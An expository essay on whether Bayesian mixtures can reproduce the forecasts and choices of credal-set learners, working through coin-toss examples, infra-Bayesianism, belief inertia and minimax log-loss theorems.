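# Whether a Bayesian mixture can reproduce everything a credal-set learner does

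## The two kinds of learner and what it means to tell them apart

An agent that has to predict or act often does not know the relevant probabilities. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability, or weight, to each possible distribution and averages over them. An agent using imprecise probability keeps a set of distributions without weights and often chooses the option that does best in the worst case. The formulas for the two methods look very different, but it is harder to settle whether an outsider could tell the agents apart by watching them, because a Bayesian has a great deal of freedom in what to put weights on.

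### A coin and two ways of not knowing its chance

Take a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and suppose that nobody can say anything more exact about it.

A Bayesian starts from a prior, which is a set of weights on the possible chances of heads, chosen before the first toss. One symmetric prior puts weight 1/2 on each of the chances 1/4 and 3/4. Their average is 1/2, so this Bayesian gives heads a probability of 1/2. A prior spread evenly over the whole interval gives the same result. Such an average is called a Bayesian mixture, which is a single distribution built from several hypotheses and their weights. The mixture also gives probabilities for longer runs. Under the two-point prior, two heads in a row have probability 5/16 (the average of 1/16 and 9/16), whereas a coin known to be fair would give 1/4.

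After each toss, the Bayesian applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the toss under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights to add up to one. After a single head, the two-point prior becomes 1/4 on the low chance and 3/4 on the high one, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 5/8. Under the evenly spread prior it rises only to 13/24, so two Bayesians who agree about the first toss can disagree about the second.

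The other learner holds only the interval, which is an example of a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, here the chances 1/4 and 3/4, and "convex" means that it includes every weighted average of its members. The learner assigns no weights to the members. This is usually called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 about uncertainty that nobody can measure. The Bayesian with the evenly spread prior assigns probability 1/2 to the coin's chance being below 1/2, while the credal-set learner assigns no probability to it.

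This learner values a bet by the worst member of the set for that bet. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expectation of a payoff under a credal set as the smallest expectation that any member gives, which is called the lower expectation. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 1/2 under a symmetric prior and 1/4 under the worst member of the set. A bet that pays 1 on tails is also worth 1/4, since the worst member for that bet gives heads a chance of 3/4. Holding both bets guarantees a payoff of 1, so the lower expectation of the pair is 1, but the two separate values add up to only 1/2. Under a single distribution, the values of the two bets would always add up to the value of the pair.

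That example also shows why the set contains more information than a pair of intervals. The probabilities of heads and tails can each be anywhere in [1/4, 3/4], but in every member of the set they sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) warns that summarizing a set by intervals loses such connections.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. Offered the bet on heads or a sure payment of 2/5, the maximin learner takes the payment because the bet's lower expectation is only 1/4, while the Bayesian with a symmetric prior takes the bet because its expectation is 1/2. Requiring the set to be convex doesn't affect choices under this rule, because an expectation is linear in the probabilities and its minimum therefore always occurs at an extreme point of the set. A learner who held only the chances 1/4 and 3/4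 would choose exactly as one who held the full interval does.

There is an ambiguity in "a coin whose chance lies between 1/4 and 3/4" that matters a good deal. The coin may have one fixed chance. Or its chance may move about inside the interval from toss to toss. Or something may set the chance of each toss after seeing the earlier ones. Consider a bet that pays 1 if two tosses match:

- If the chance is fixed, the lower expectation is 1/2, and the worst case is a fair coin.
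- If the chance can move, it is 3/8: the worst case is a chance of 1/4 on one toss and 3/4 on the other.
- If the chance can depend on the first toss, it is 1/4, because heads can become unlikely after a head and likely after a tail.

Appel and Kosoy build their theory on the most permissive of these readings, in which nature may choose adversarially from the set, based on everything that has happened so far.

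### Why anyone would hold a set

The older reason, given by the philosopher Isaac Levi, is that even a perfectly clear-headed agent may find that the evidence supports no exact number. *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) insists that this applies to superhumans too, so more computing power would not supply one. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits Levi with the term "credal set" and Peter Walley with the general theory built around such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* attributes the popularity of the name "imprecise probability" largely to Walley's 1991 book.

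The standard illustration compares a coin known to be fair with an untested coin. A Bayesian with a symmetric prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, but the difference in evidence affects how readily that forecast changes. After one observed head, the forecast stays at 1/2 for the fair coin and moves to 5/8 for the untested one (under the two-point prior). But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not justify paying more today for a single bet on the fair coin, which many people want to do.

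The newer reason is that the world may be too large for any of the agent's hypotheses to match the true environment, a problem called non-realizability. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, addresses this problem by applying the credal set from imprecise probability to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. If the true environment has any weight in the prior, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian's predictions will converge to the truth, at least for the course of action that the agent is following. The theorem gives no such guarantee if the true environment has no weight.

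Brittany Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the problem with coin tosses. A learner starts with a uniform prior over all chances of heads from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If heads and tails strictly alternate, this forecast settles at 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, and that side then fails to appear for more tosses than there have been so far. Yet a learner that claimed only that the running share of heads stays between 1/4 and 3/4 from the second toss onward would be right, although no fixed chance of heads describes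 the sequence.

Appel and Kosoy argue that real environments will often be of this kind, because any family of models that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, and the physical world is far too complex for an agent inside it to compute. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities give a household robot a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. The robot has only a set of probability distributions for the people around it, whose habits may shift in response to it.

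Daniel Filan, interviewing Kosoy on his podcast AXRP, asked why someone with a convex set of distributions shouldn't put a mixture over the whole set and remain a Bayesian. Kosoy answered with the example of an infinite string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest could be anything. The credal set contains every distribution that makes those bits zero, so it leaves the others open, but any mixture over the set makes definite predictions about them. Since an agent can only compute with fairly simple distributions, one that uses a mixture ends up certain that the other bits follow some fairly simple law, which may be false. Kosoy calls this a dogmatic belief in low complexity.

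Part of her reply holds even with unlimited computation. For any single distribution over bit strings, there is a string on which it never forecasts better than a coin flip. We can build that string by choosing, at each place, a bit to which the distribution gives probability at most one half, given the bits so far. Such a string might never turn up, though, because something in the environment would have to model the agent to produce it.

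But neither version of the argument from non-realizability gives a reason to hold an interval for a coin with one fixed chance, because the uniform prior on [1/4, 3/4] includes the true chance and updating it will converge on that chance. The argument needs a coin whose chance changes in ways the agent cannot model. Levi's argument from thin evidence also covers the fixed coin.

Infra-Bayesian agents also use priors. Kosoy explained to Filan that they put an ordinary prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions. An agent with weight 1/2 on "the coin is fair" and weight 1/2 on "the chance is somewhere in [1/4, 3/4]" would value the bet on heads at 3/8, halfway between 1/2 and 1/4. (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the full formalism, which also attaches an offset term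 to the probabilities for use in updating.) So the dispute is about whether an agent must also assign weights to the distributions within each set.

A Bayesian can make a better version of Filan's challenge by putting the prior on whatever picks the distribution, such as a hidden setting for each toss or an opponent's strategy, which enlarges the hypothesis space. Putting weights only on the members of the set achieves little, because averaging them leaves a single probability for heads, 1/2 under a symmetric prior, instead of an interval. But a Bayesian who is sure that an opponent will set the chance of heads to 1/4 if she bets on heads, and to 3/4 if she bets on tails, values each bet at 1/4, just as the maximin learner does.

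### Equivalent with respect to what?

Two learners are observationally equivalent relative to a class of observations if they agree on every observation in that class, so any claim of equivalence has to specify the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares precise and imprecise probability to Newtonian mechanics and relativity, which are "empirically indistinguishable" in normal circumstances. The analogy is reasonable, but it leaves open which circumstances count as normal.

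Economics has a worked example that specifies the class of data used to compare the two learners. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, studied a consumer who distrusts the available model of future income and saves more as a precaution. According to QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, they found that data on consumption and investment alone cannot distinguish this distrust from a difference in impatience. With a suitable adjustment to the discount rate, a consumer who trusts the model saves exactly as much as one who distrusts it. This result does not automatically extend to other data, such as asset prices.

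The order of the quantifiers matters too. Showing that one mixture, fixed beforehand, agrees with the credal-set learner on every observation in the class is a much stronger result than showing that, for each observation, some mixture agrees with the learner on it. For example, a probability of 1/4 for heads reproduces the worst-case value of the bet on heads, and a probability of 3/4 for heads reproduces that of the bet on tails, but a single Bayesian cannot assign both probabilities.

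Six classes of observation are worth keeping apart:

1. Forecasts, meaning the probabilities that a learner announces for the next toss or for a run of tosses.
2. Data, meaning the record of heads and tails. Here the coin is under examination and not the learner: could any record reveal that the tosses came from a set of distributions and not from a single one?
3. One choice with known payoffs, such as the bet on heads against a sure 2/5.
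4. Several choices on the same evidence, such as the prices that a learner puts on heads and on tails before any toss.
5. Reactions to information: how the learner's choices change after a toss, and whether it would pay to see one or pay not to.
6. Internal states, which an investigator can examine only by opening the learner up, for instance by reading the activations inside a trained neural network.

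### Same output, same stored information, same rule

People who say that a Bayesian "can do the same thing" may mean that it produces the same output, stores the same information, or follows the same rule. The coin example includes cases where one of these claims is true and another is false.

A program that stores the numbers 1/4 and 3/4 values the bet on heads at 1/2 if it averages them with equal weights, and at 1/4 if it takes the smaller one. An investigator who found only these numbers could not tell which kind of learner the program was. Even if the investigator confirmed that they formed a credal set, the decision rule would still be unknown. Levi did not require maximin. He allowed any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, and treated the worst case as an optional further test. Suppose an agent's set includes chances of heads of 3/10 and 3/5, and it is offered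 either the bet on heads or a sure 2/5. Under Levi's rule it may take either, because the payment is better if the chance is 3/10 and the bet is better if it is 3/5. A maximin learner with the same set must take the payment.

Matching choices also don't show that two learners use the same internal procedure. A Bayesian who puts all the weight on the chance 1/4 also takes the sure 2/5, but stores no interval. If a credal set shrinks to the single chance 1/2, minimizing over it and averaging over it give the same number in every decision, though the two procedures differ. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends the savings result to a population of consumers who disagree about what generates their income but still behave identically.

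Levi was particularly worried about confusing uncertainty about someone's probability with a belief that is itself an interval. Suppose an observer has established only that somebody's probability for heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The interval contains the possible values of a single probability, and the person who holds it may be an ordinary Bayesian. A credal-set learner's belief is the interval itself, with no single hidden probability underlying it. Levi thought that Bayesians habitually reduced the second case to the first, and he called the reduction illegitimate. He illustrated the point with a pair of choices that no single hidden probability could explain.

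## Four ways to add a hidden choice to a Bayesian's hypotheses

A Bayesian can put her prior on whatever sets the chance of each toss. This does more than treat an interval of chances as uncertainty about a single number, which is the approach Levi objected to.

Let Θ be the set of chances of heads that a toss may have, either the whole interval from 1/4 to 3/4 or only its two ends. A history is a record of the agent's actions and the tosses so far. A policy is a complete plan that specifies an action after every possible history. The hidden choice can then take four forms:

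1. A fixed chance. Something picks one member of Θ before the first toss, and it applies to every toss. The hidden choice is a single element of Θ, and the prior is a distribution over Θ.
2. A redrawn chance. Each toss gets a new chance, drawn independently from the same distribution. The hidden choice is a function from rounds to Θ, and the prior ranges over sequences of chances.
3. An opponent who sees the history. The hidden choice is a function that takes a history and the agent's current action and returns an element of Θ. The prior ranges over such functions, which are the opponent's possible strategies.
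4. An opponent who sees the policy. The hidden choice is a function that takes the agent's whole policy and a history and returns an element of Θ. The prior ranges over these functions.

Each form includes the one before it as a special case. For example, a fixed chance is a sequence that never changes, and a sequence is a strategy that depends only on the round number. The number of possibilities grows very quickly from one form to the next. If only the lowest and highest chances are allowed and the opponent reacts only to the tosses, there are 2 fixed chances, 1,024 sequences and 2^1023 strategies for ten tosses.

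*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses functions of the third form. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only what that option yields. In one version, nature's choice can depend on the option the agent has just picked, and in another it can depend only on earlier rounds. The difference matters for bets on a coin. An opponent who sets the coin's chance after the agent has bet can make the agent's side unlikely. An opponent who sets it beforehand can do so only by knowing what the bet will be, which seeing the agent's policy reveals.

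Such an opponent can also react to what the agent would do in situations that never arise. For example, it could give the first toss a low chance of heads whenever the agent's policy is to double the stake after a loss, even if the agent wins and never doubles. A Bayesian who is certain of the right opponent of this kind values every policy, not just a single bet, at its worst case.

Believing in an opponent is sometimes reasonable, because a person who offers a bet may well know something the other person doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who avoid bets at unknown odds are applying habits suited to odds that somebody can manipulate.

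### Eight heads in ten tosses

Suppose that the coin lands heads 8 times in 10, and that the chances 1/4 and 3/4 were equally likely at first.

If the chance of heads is fixed, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 over 1/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. Eight heads and two tails therefore give odds of 3^6, or 729 to 1. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss is (729 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4)/730, which is about 0.749.

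If the chance is redrawn before each toss, the Bayesian's forecast stays at 0.5. When the third toss lands heads, she becomes 75% confident that it had the high chance, but the next toss gets a fresh draw, so her forecast for it doesn't change. Even 800 heads in 1,000 tosses would leave it at 0.5. Her forecasts are the same as those of someone who is certain that the coin is fair.

A hypothesis can also fall between a fixed chance and one that is redrawn on every toss. If the chance stays the same from one toss to the next nine times in ten and otherwise switches to the other value, a single head raises the forecast to 0.6. The same head raises it to 0.625 if the chance is fixed, and leaves it at 0.5 if the chance is redrawn every time.

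If the opponent sees the history, the order of the tosses can also matter. Suppose the first toss is fair and the Bayesian gives equal weight to two strategies. The first gives a chance of 3/4 to whichever side came up last, and the second gives it 1/4. If the eight heads came before the two tails, eight of the nine tosses after the first matched the toss before. The odds in favour of the first strategy are then 3^7, or 2,187 to 1, and the forecast for heads is about 0.250, even though four fifths of the tosses were heads. If the two tails came first, the forecast is about 0.750.

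A Bayesian who spreads her prior evenly over all 2^1023 strategies learns nothing. Each new history brings in a part of the strategy that no earlier toss has tested, so her forecast is always 0.5. A large hypothesis space doesn't help a Bayesian learn unless her prior connects what she has seen to what comes next.

Letting the opponent see the policy adds nothing to these forecasts if the agent follows one policy throughout, because the opponent's response to a fixed policy is a strategy of the third form. Seeing the policy matters only when the agent compares policies.

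### Why a prior over chances can disappear

A prior over chances is a distribution over distributions, and for a single toss the upper layer has no effect of its own. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012), in *Classical Subjective Expected Utility*, set out the two layers. Their decision maker knows that one of a given class of probability models generates the data, and holds a prior μ over the models m. An act f leads to the outcome f(s) in state s, and u measures how good that outcome is. When there are finitely many models and states, the value of the act is

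V(f) = Σ_m μ(m) Σ_s m(s) u(f(s)).

The two sums can change places. Writing p(s) = Σ_m μ(m) m(s) for the average probability of s gives

V(f) = Σ_s p(s) u(f(s)),

which is the ordinary expected utility of somebody with the single distribution p. So if only the next toss matters, a Bayesian who splits her weight between 1/4 and 3/4 makes the same choices as one who spreads it over the whole interval, or one who is certain that the coin is fair. All three have a mean of 1/2.

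An observer can sometimes infer the prior from the average. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine the prior uniquely if and only if the models are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only when every weight is zero. If the observer knows that the agent considers only the chances 1/4 and 3/4, a forecast of 1/2 can come only from equal weights. If the agent also considers a chance of 1/2, the same forecast fits any prior that gives 1/4 and 3/4 equal weight, because 1/2 is their average.

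Longer records help if the chance stays fixed. Over an infinite run of tosses, different chances lead to different shares of heads, so each model gives probability one to a set of sequences that the others give probability zero, which makes the models linearly independent. But if the chance is redrawn every round, the averaging happens again on every toss, and the probabilities of the tosses depend only on the mean of the distribution behind the draws, however long the record is.

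### Credal sets that do not narrow

The usual way to update a credal set is pointwise conditioning, which means applying Bayes' rule to each member separately. Take the set spanned by two laws, one with a chance of 1/4 on every toss and one with a chance of 3/4 on every toss. Each member of this set puts some weight w on the high chance and 1 − w on the low one, so each is the prior of a Bayesian who believes in a fixed chance. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, w becomes

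729w/(1 + 728w).

A weight of 1/2 rises to 729/730. But weights of 0 and 1 don't change, and since the formula is continuous, some member still has each value in between. For example, the member whose weight is now 1/2 started with w = 1/730. The forecasts for the next toss therefore still span [1/4, 3/4], as they would after any other finite record. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same derivation for any two rival hypotheses and traces the problem back to at least Levi's 1980 work.

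Every member that started with w of at least 1/10 now gives heads a probability above 0.74, so it is odd to say that nothing has changed. But to say that most members now favour heads, we would need a measure over the members, and a credal set doesn't come with one.

A set that allows any chance in [1/4, 3/4] on every toss, whatever happened before, also keeps its full interval, because past tosses don't restrict the next chance. But every member of the set spanned by the fixed-chance laws gives two tosses a probability of 5/8 of matching, while the lower probability of a match is 1/4 in the set where the chance can vary freely.

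So an observer can't conclude that a learner holds a credal set just because its beliefs fail to narrow. The Bayesian with a redrawn chance has a single number, 0.5, where the credal-set learner has an interval, but neither learns from the tosses.

Narrowing doesn't show that a learner is Bayesian, either. Suppose we restrict w to values between 1/10 and 9/10. The forecasts span [0.3, 0.7] at first, but only about [0.744, 0.750] after 8 heads in 10 tosses. This fits Walley's view, quoted in the encyclopedia, that a completely uninformative prior set is useless in practice but a nearly uninformative one can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

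How many beliefs inertia affects depends on why one holds a set of priors. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it affects almost all the beliefs of anyone who insists on including every prior that the evidence allows. Before any evidence comes in, that rule allows nearly every prior. His main target is the philosopher James Joyce, who accepts inertia for a coin of unknown bias on the grounds that somebody who knows nothing about the bias also doesn't know how the tosses should change her mind. Accepting inertia seems fair for the coin, but much less so for nearly every belief. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds the worry that an agent's beliefs could depend on whether it gathered its evidence before or after it became aware of new possibilities.

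Leaving out the most extreme priors isn't always enough to restore learning. Vallinder proves this with beta distributions, a family of priors over the chance of heads. Each has two positive parameters, α and β, which work like counts of heads and tails already seen. The forecast for heads starts at α/(α + β) and becomes (α + y)/(α + β + n) after y heads in n tosses. With α = 300 and β = 700, 8 heads in 10 tosses raise it only from 0.3 to about 0.305, and larger parameters in the same ratio would move it even less. Because the parameters can be arbitrarily large, the forecasts from a set that contains every beta prior with a mean between 0.3 and 0.7 will still cover that whole range after any finite number of tosses.

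Limiting the sum α + β prevents inertia. If the sum is fixed at 2, the initial forecast can be anything between 0 and 1, but after 8 heads in 10 tosses it must lie between 2/3 and 5/6. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of α to β, but this seems to be a mistake, because it only limits the initial mean and his own theorem still applies. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets.

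Another remedy is to change the update rule so that it drops members that gave the actual record a very low probability. If we drop every member of the two-law set that gave the ten tosses less than a tenth of the probability that the best member gave them, the interval shrinks to about [0.744, 0.750]. The cutoff of a tenth is arbitrary, though, and the encyclopedia notes that the general idea still needs to be made precise.

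Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, add weights to the members of the credal set. Their example is an urn with 100 balls, each red, yellow or blue, in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Each member of the credal set fixes the proportions, so a red ball doesn't change that member's forecast for the next draw. They then add a set of distributions over the members, a set of distributions over those distributions, and so on. They conjecture that almost all the distributions at high levels approach an even spread over the original members. Under an even spread, one red ball raises the probability of red on the next draw from 1/3 to slightly more than 1/2. If the conjecture is right, the agent can learn again because it has in effect become an ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior.

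### Ordinary weights over credal sets

Infra-Bayesianism puts weights on whole credal sets, not on their members. Suppose one hypothesis lets the chance of heads on each toss be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, another lets it be anything from 1/2 to 3/4, and each has weight 1/2. The bet on heads has a lower expectation of 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so the agent values it at 3/8. By symmetry, it also values the bet on tails at 3/8.

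Suppose that about 70% of a long run of tosses land heads. Every member of the low set gives a probability below 10^−30 to 700 or more heads in 1,000 tosses, so the agent can safely conclude that the high hypothesis holds. It then values the bet on heads at 1/2 and the bet on tails at 1/4. With only these two hypotheses, those values stay the same however long the run continues, because the agent still assumes the worst chance that the high set allows. If a Bayesian believed in a fixed chance and had an even prior over the interval, its value for the bet on heads would approach 0.7.

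Ten tosses are not enough to settle the matter. One member of the low set gives a 1/2 chance of heads to each toss that in fact landed heads and a 1/4 chance of heads to each that landed tails. This member gives the record of 8 heads nine times the lowest probability that any member of the high set gives it. A credal set has a range of probabilities for any record, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine how to change the weights on the sets. This is one reason infra-Bayesianism needs its own update rule.

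For a single decision, a prior over credal sets also collapses, but to a single credal set. For example, equal weights on the low and high hypotheses give the same lower expectations for bets on the next toss as the interval [3/8, 5/8].

Kosoy illustrates what an agent can and can't learn with a city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the crossing road is an unknown constant, and so is the expected total for the beach and the cinema together. The split between the beach and the cinema may change unpredictably from day to day, and may even depend on the lights. The two constants determine the credal set, and the adversary chooses the split within it. A Bayesian would also put a prior on the split, and would then have a forecast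 for it.

Kosoy's algorithm has no prior over the constants, and its guarantee holds whatever they are. Its shortfall is measured against the best result the city could secure against the worst possible drivers if it knew the constants from the start. Over N days, the total shortfall grows roughly like the square root of N, so the average shortfall per day tends to zero. Matching that result is a weaker standard than doing as well as possible against the drivers the city actually has.

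According to Kosoy, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about things it has no way of learning. Critics often say that such a theory always assumes the worst. One reader of the early posts on infra-Bayesianism pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, and that nobody should plan their life around that. Kosoy replied that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly.

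I think that answers the charge as stated, but only if the prior contains a suitable hypothesis, and pessimism can still affect choices before the agent has learned it. Suppose an agent gives weight v to the hypothesis that the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the rest to a fair coin. The first hypothesis doesn't affect a choice between betting on heads and betting on tails, because both bets have a worst-case value of 0 under it. But the bet on heads is worth (1 − v)/2 overall, so the agent prefers a sure payment of 2/5 whenever v is more than 1/5.

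Kosoy justifies putting weights on the sets by arguing that one of them may contain the truth even if the truth lies outside all the agent's exact hypotheses. This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to put weights on the sets after refusing to put them on the members. We can imagine starting with a prior over exact hypotheses that favours simple ones but is impossible to compute with, then replacing each hypothesis with a manageable set that includes it and giving the set that hypothesis's weight.

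She also offers a reading in which the weights express how much the agent minds doing badly under each hypothesis, rather than degrees of belief. Complicated hypotheses get less weight because they are harder to learn. If the weighted average of the shortfalls is ε, the shortfall under a hypothesis with weight q is at most ε/q. Under Kosoy's framework, someone who rejects even these weights can put a credal set over the hypotheses instead.

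## What forecasts alone can reveal

If an observer sees only the probability of heads that a learner announces before each toss, a Bayesian can always match what the observer sees. The proof is short, but it constructs the Bayesian's hypothesis from the forecasts themselves. It is harder to determine whether a prior that someone might actually hold would give the same forecasts.

### One forecast per toss is always Bayesian

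A forecasting rule takes the record of past tosses and returns a probability for each result of the next one. Write q(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) for the probability that the rule gives to the result x_t. The chain rule of probability turns these forecasts into a probability for a whole record:

q(x_1, …, x_n) = q(x_1) · q(x_2 | x_1) · … · q(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}).

The probabilities that the forecasting rule gives to all records of a given length add up to one and agree with those it gives to shorter records. The rule therefore defines a single distribution over infinite sequences, as Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. A Bayesian can put her whole prior on that distribution. Updating then leaves her prior unchanged, and her forecast after any record is the distribution's conditional probability given that record, which equals the rule's forecast.

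A forecasting rule might give heads a probability of 3/4 when the number of heads so far is even, and 1/4 when it is odd. A Bayesian who is certain that the coin works this way makes the same forecasts. She gives a head followed by a tail a probability of 9/16, and a tail followed by a head only 3/16.

The argument applies only if the learner gives exactly one distribution for each record. A credal-set learner that answers 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails fails this condition, because the two answers add up to 1/2. A learner whose answer depends on the stakes also fails it. But if a credal-set learner has to announce one probability per toss, some Bayesian matches its forecasts, however the credal-set learner picks them.

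This equivalence would hold for any rule, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts could come from a natural prior, such as one over fixed chances of heads. Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts for an infinite run of tosses come from a prior over fixed chances exactly when the probability of a record doesn't depend on the order of its tosses. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and the odd-and-even rule fails it.

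Bayesians find it hard to say what makes a prior natural. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild imagines a student who needs a prior for oddly shaped coins of unknown material. She can't state exact probabilities, but a run such as 101010101010 would surprise her. He suggests that she write a procedure that lists longer and longer surprising sequences, then keep every prior under which the list is a valid test for non-random data. He proves that at least one computable prior always passes. The method returns a set of priors without weights, so a Bayesian who uses it starts with something like a credal set.

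### The best worst-case forecaster is a mixture

A much stronger result holds when the learner chooses its forecasts by the worst case and pays for errors by log loss. Log loss charges a forecaster −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a result that had probability 1/2 costs one bit and a result that had probability 1/4 costs two. Let P_θ be the distribution of the record when the chance of heads is θ. The expected excess loss of a forecaster q over someone who knows θ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

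D(P_θ ‖ q) = Σ_x P_θ(x) log₂ [P_θ(x)/q(x)].

A minimax forecaster makes the largest excess loss over the class as small as possible. The redundancy-capacity theorem identifies this forecaster. It is the Bayesian mixture under a least favourable prior, which here means the prior that makes the data as informative as possible about θ. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits the theorem to Robert Gallager. In symbols, with q_w for the mixture under prior w,

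min_q max_θ D(P_θ ‖ q) = max_w Σ_θ w(θ) D(P_θ ‖ q_w).

The sum on the right is the mutual information between θ and the record, and its maximum is what engineers call the capacity of a channel. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) and *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) both give short proofs, which run as follows:

1. The largest excess loss over θ equals the largest average excess loss over all priors w, because an average can't exceed the maximum and a prior may put all its weight on the worst θ.
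2. The average is convex in q and linear in w, so the minimax theorem allows us to choose w first and q second.
3. For a fixed w, the average excess loss of q equals that of q_w plus D(q_w ‖ q). The last term is never negative and is zero only if q = q_w, so the mixture is the best reply to w.

The third step also shows that the minimax forecaster is unique. Any other forecaster would do worse than the mixture on average under the least favourable prior, and therefore worse for at least one θ.

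For one toss of the coin with a chance between 1/4 and 3/4, the least favourable prior puts weight 1/2 on each end. The forecast is 1/2 and the worst excess loss is about 0.19 bits. For two tosses with a fixed chance, the same prior is still least favourable, so the minimax forecaster announces 1/2 and then, after a head, 5/8. For twenty tosses, this prior is no longer least favourable. If the coin is fair, the two-point mixture loses about 2.1 bits more than a forecaster who knows the chance, but if the chance is at either end, the excess is less than one bit. Reducing the worst excess loss requires a prior that also puts weight on chances inside the interval. So a Bayesian may need a different prior for each number of tosses to match the minimax forecaster.

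The theorem only concerns the worst case, but Neri Merhav and Meir Feder proved a stronger version, which *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* also reports. It says that the minimax forecaster's loss is close to the smallest possible for most members of the class, where "most" is measured by the weights of the least favourable prior.

Suppose now that the chance of heads can change freely within its range before each toss, perhaps depending on earlier tosses. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 has an expected excess loss of at most 0.19 bits per toss. If the chance is drawn independently from the two ends of the range before each toss, no forecaster can do better. The minimax learner therefore always forecasts 1/2, and no record of its forecasts, however long, can distinguish it from a learner who uses the independently redrawn mixture or one who is certain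 that the coin is fair.

Even for a fixed chance, the same credal set can produce the forecasts of two different Bayesians, depending on when the worst-case learner does its minimizing. If the learner plans for two tosses in advance, it follows the two-point mixture and announces 5/8 after a head. If it instead applies pointwise conditioning after the head and then looks for the best forecast of the next toss alone, its interval is still [1/4, 3/4], so it announces 1/2 again.

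### Mixtures over an arbitrary class

Ryabko's theorems extend beyond the coin to classes of any size, with any kind of dependence between observations. In *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2016) proved that every such class has a mixture of countably many of its members that reaches the best possible worst-case log loss per observation in the long run. The only condition is that a member of the class generates the data.

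His later book gives a version for finite records. For any class and any rival forecaster, Bayesian or not, there is a mixture over the class whose expected loss after n observations exceeds the rival's by at most 8 log₂ n bits plus smaller terms, whichever member of the class generates the data. Over a million observations the main term is about 160 bits, which is negligible per observation. This result matters far more to the question of equivalence than the chain-rule argument does. A Bayesian with a suitable prior on the members of a credal set can forecast nearly as well as a learner that uses the same set, however that learner turns the set into forecasts.

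The theorem can be surprising when the hypotheses are extreme. For example, the set could contain one hypothesis for each infinite sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones tends to 1/3, with each hypothesis assigning probability 1 to its own sequence. A forecaster who always gives a one the probability 1/3 loses about 0.92 bits per symbol, the lowest rate that any forecaster can guarantee on these sequences. A countable mixture of the hypotheses achieves the same rate, even though each hypothesis in it only gives probabilities of 0 or 1.

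Ryabko also shows that the gap can't always stay below a constant. His example is the class of sequences that are all zeros from some point on, with a fair-coin forecaster as the rival. The rival does badly in the long run because it loses a bit on every symbol. But any mixture over the class has to spread its weight over sequences whose zeros begin later and later, so there is always some sequence on which it temporarily falls behind the rival, and the largest such gap grows without limit.

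The choice of weights can also matter a lot. Suppose hypothesis k predicts k zeros and then only ones, and the data are all zeros. If hypothesis k has weight 2^−k, the probability that the next digit is zero stays at 1/2. If the weights fall off like 1/k², that probability tends to 1. Two Bayesians with the same hypotheses can therefore differ on whether they learn the all-zeros pattern, which none of their hypotheses predicts.

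These guarantees fail when the data can come from any source and the goal is to do as well as the best member of the class. For this non-realizable case, Ryabko constructs a class over which every Bayesian mixture forecasts poorly, although a good forecaster exists. The observations can be 0, 1 or 2. Each member of the class has its own sequence of zeros and ones, in which the share of ones tends to, say, 1/4. As long as the data follow that sequence, the member assigns probability 1/4 to a one and 3/4 to a zero. Once the data depart from the sequence, it predicts 2 with certainty from then on.

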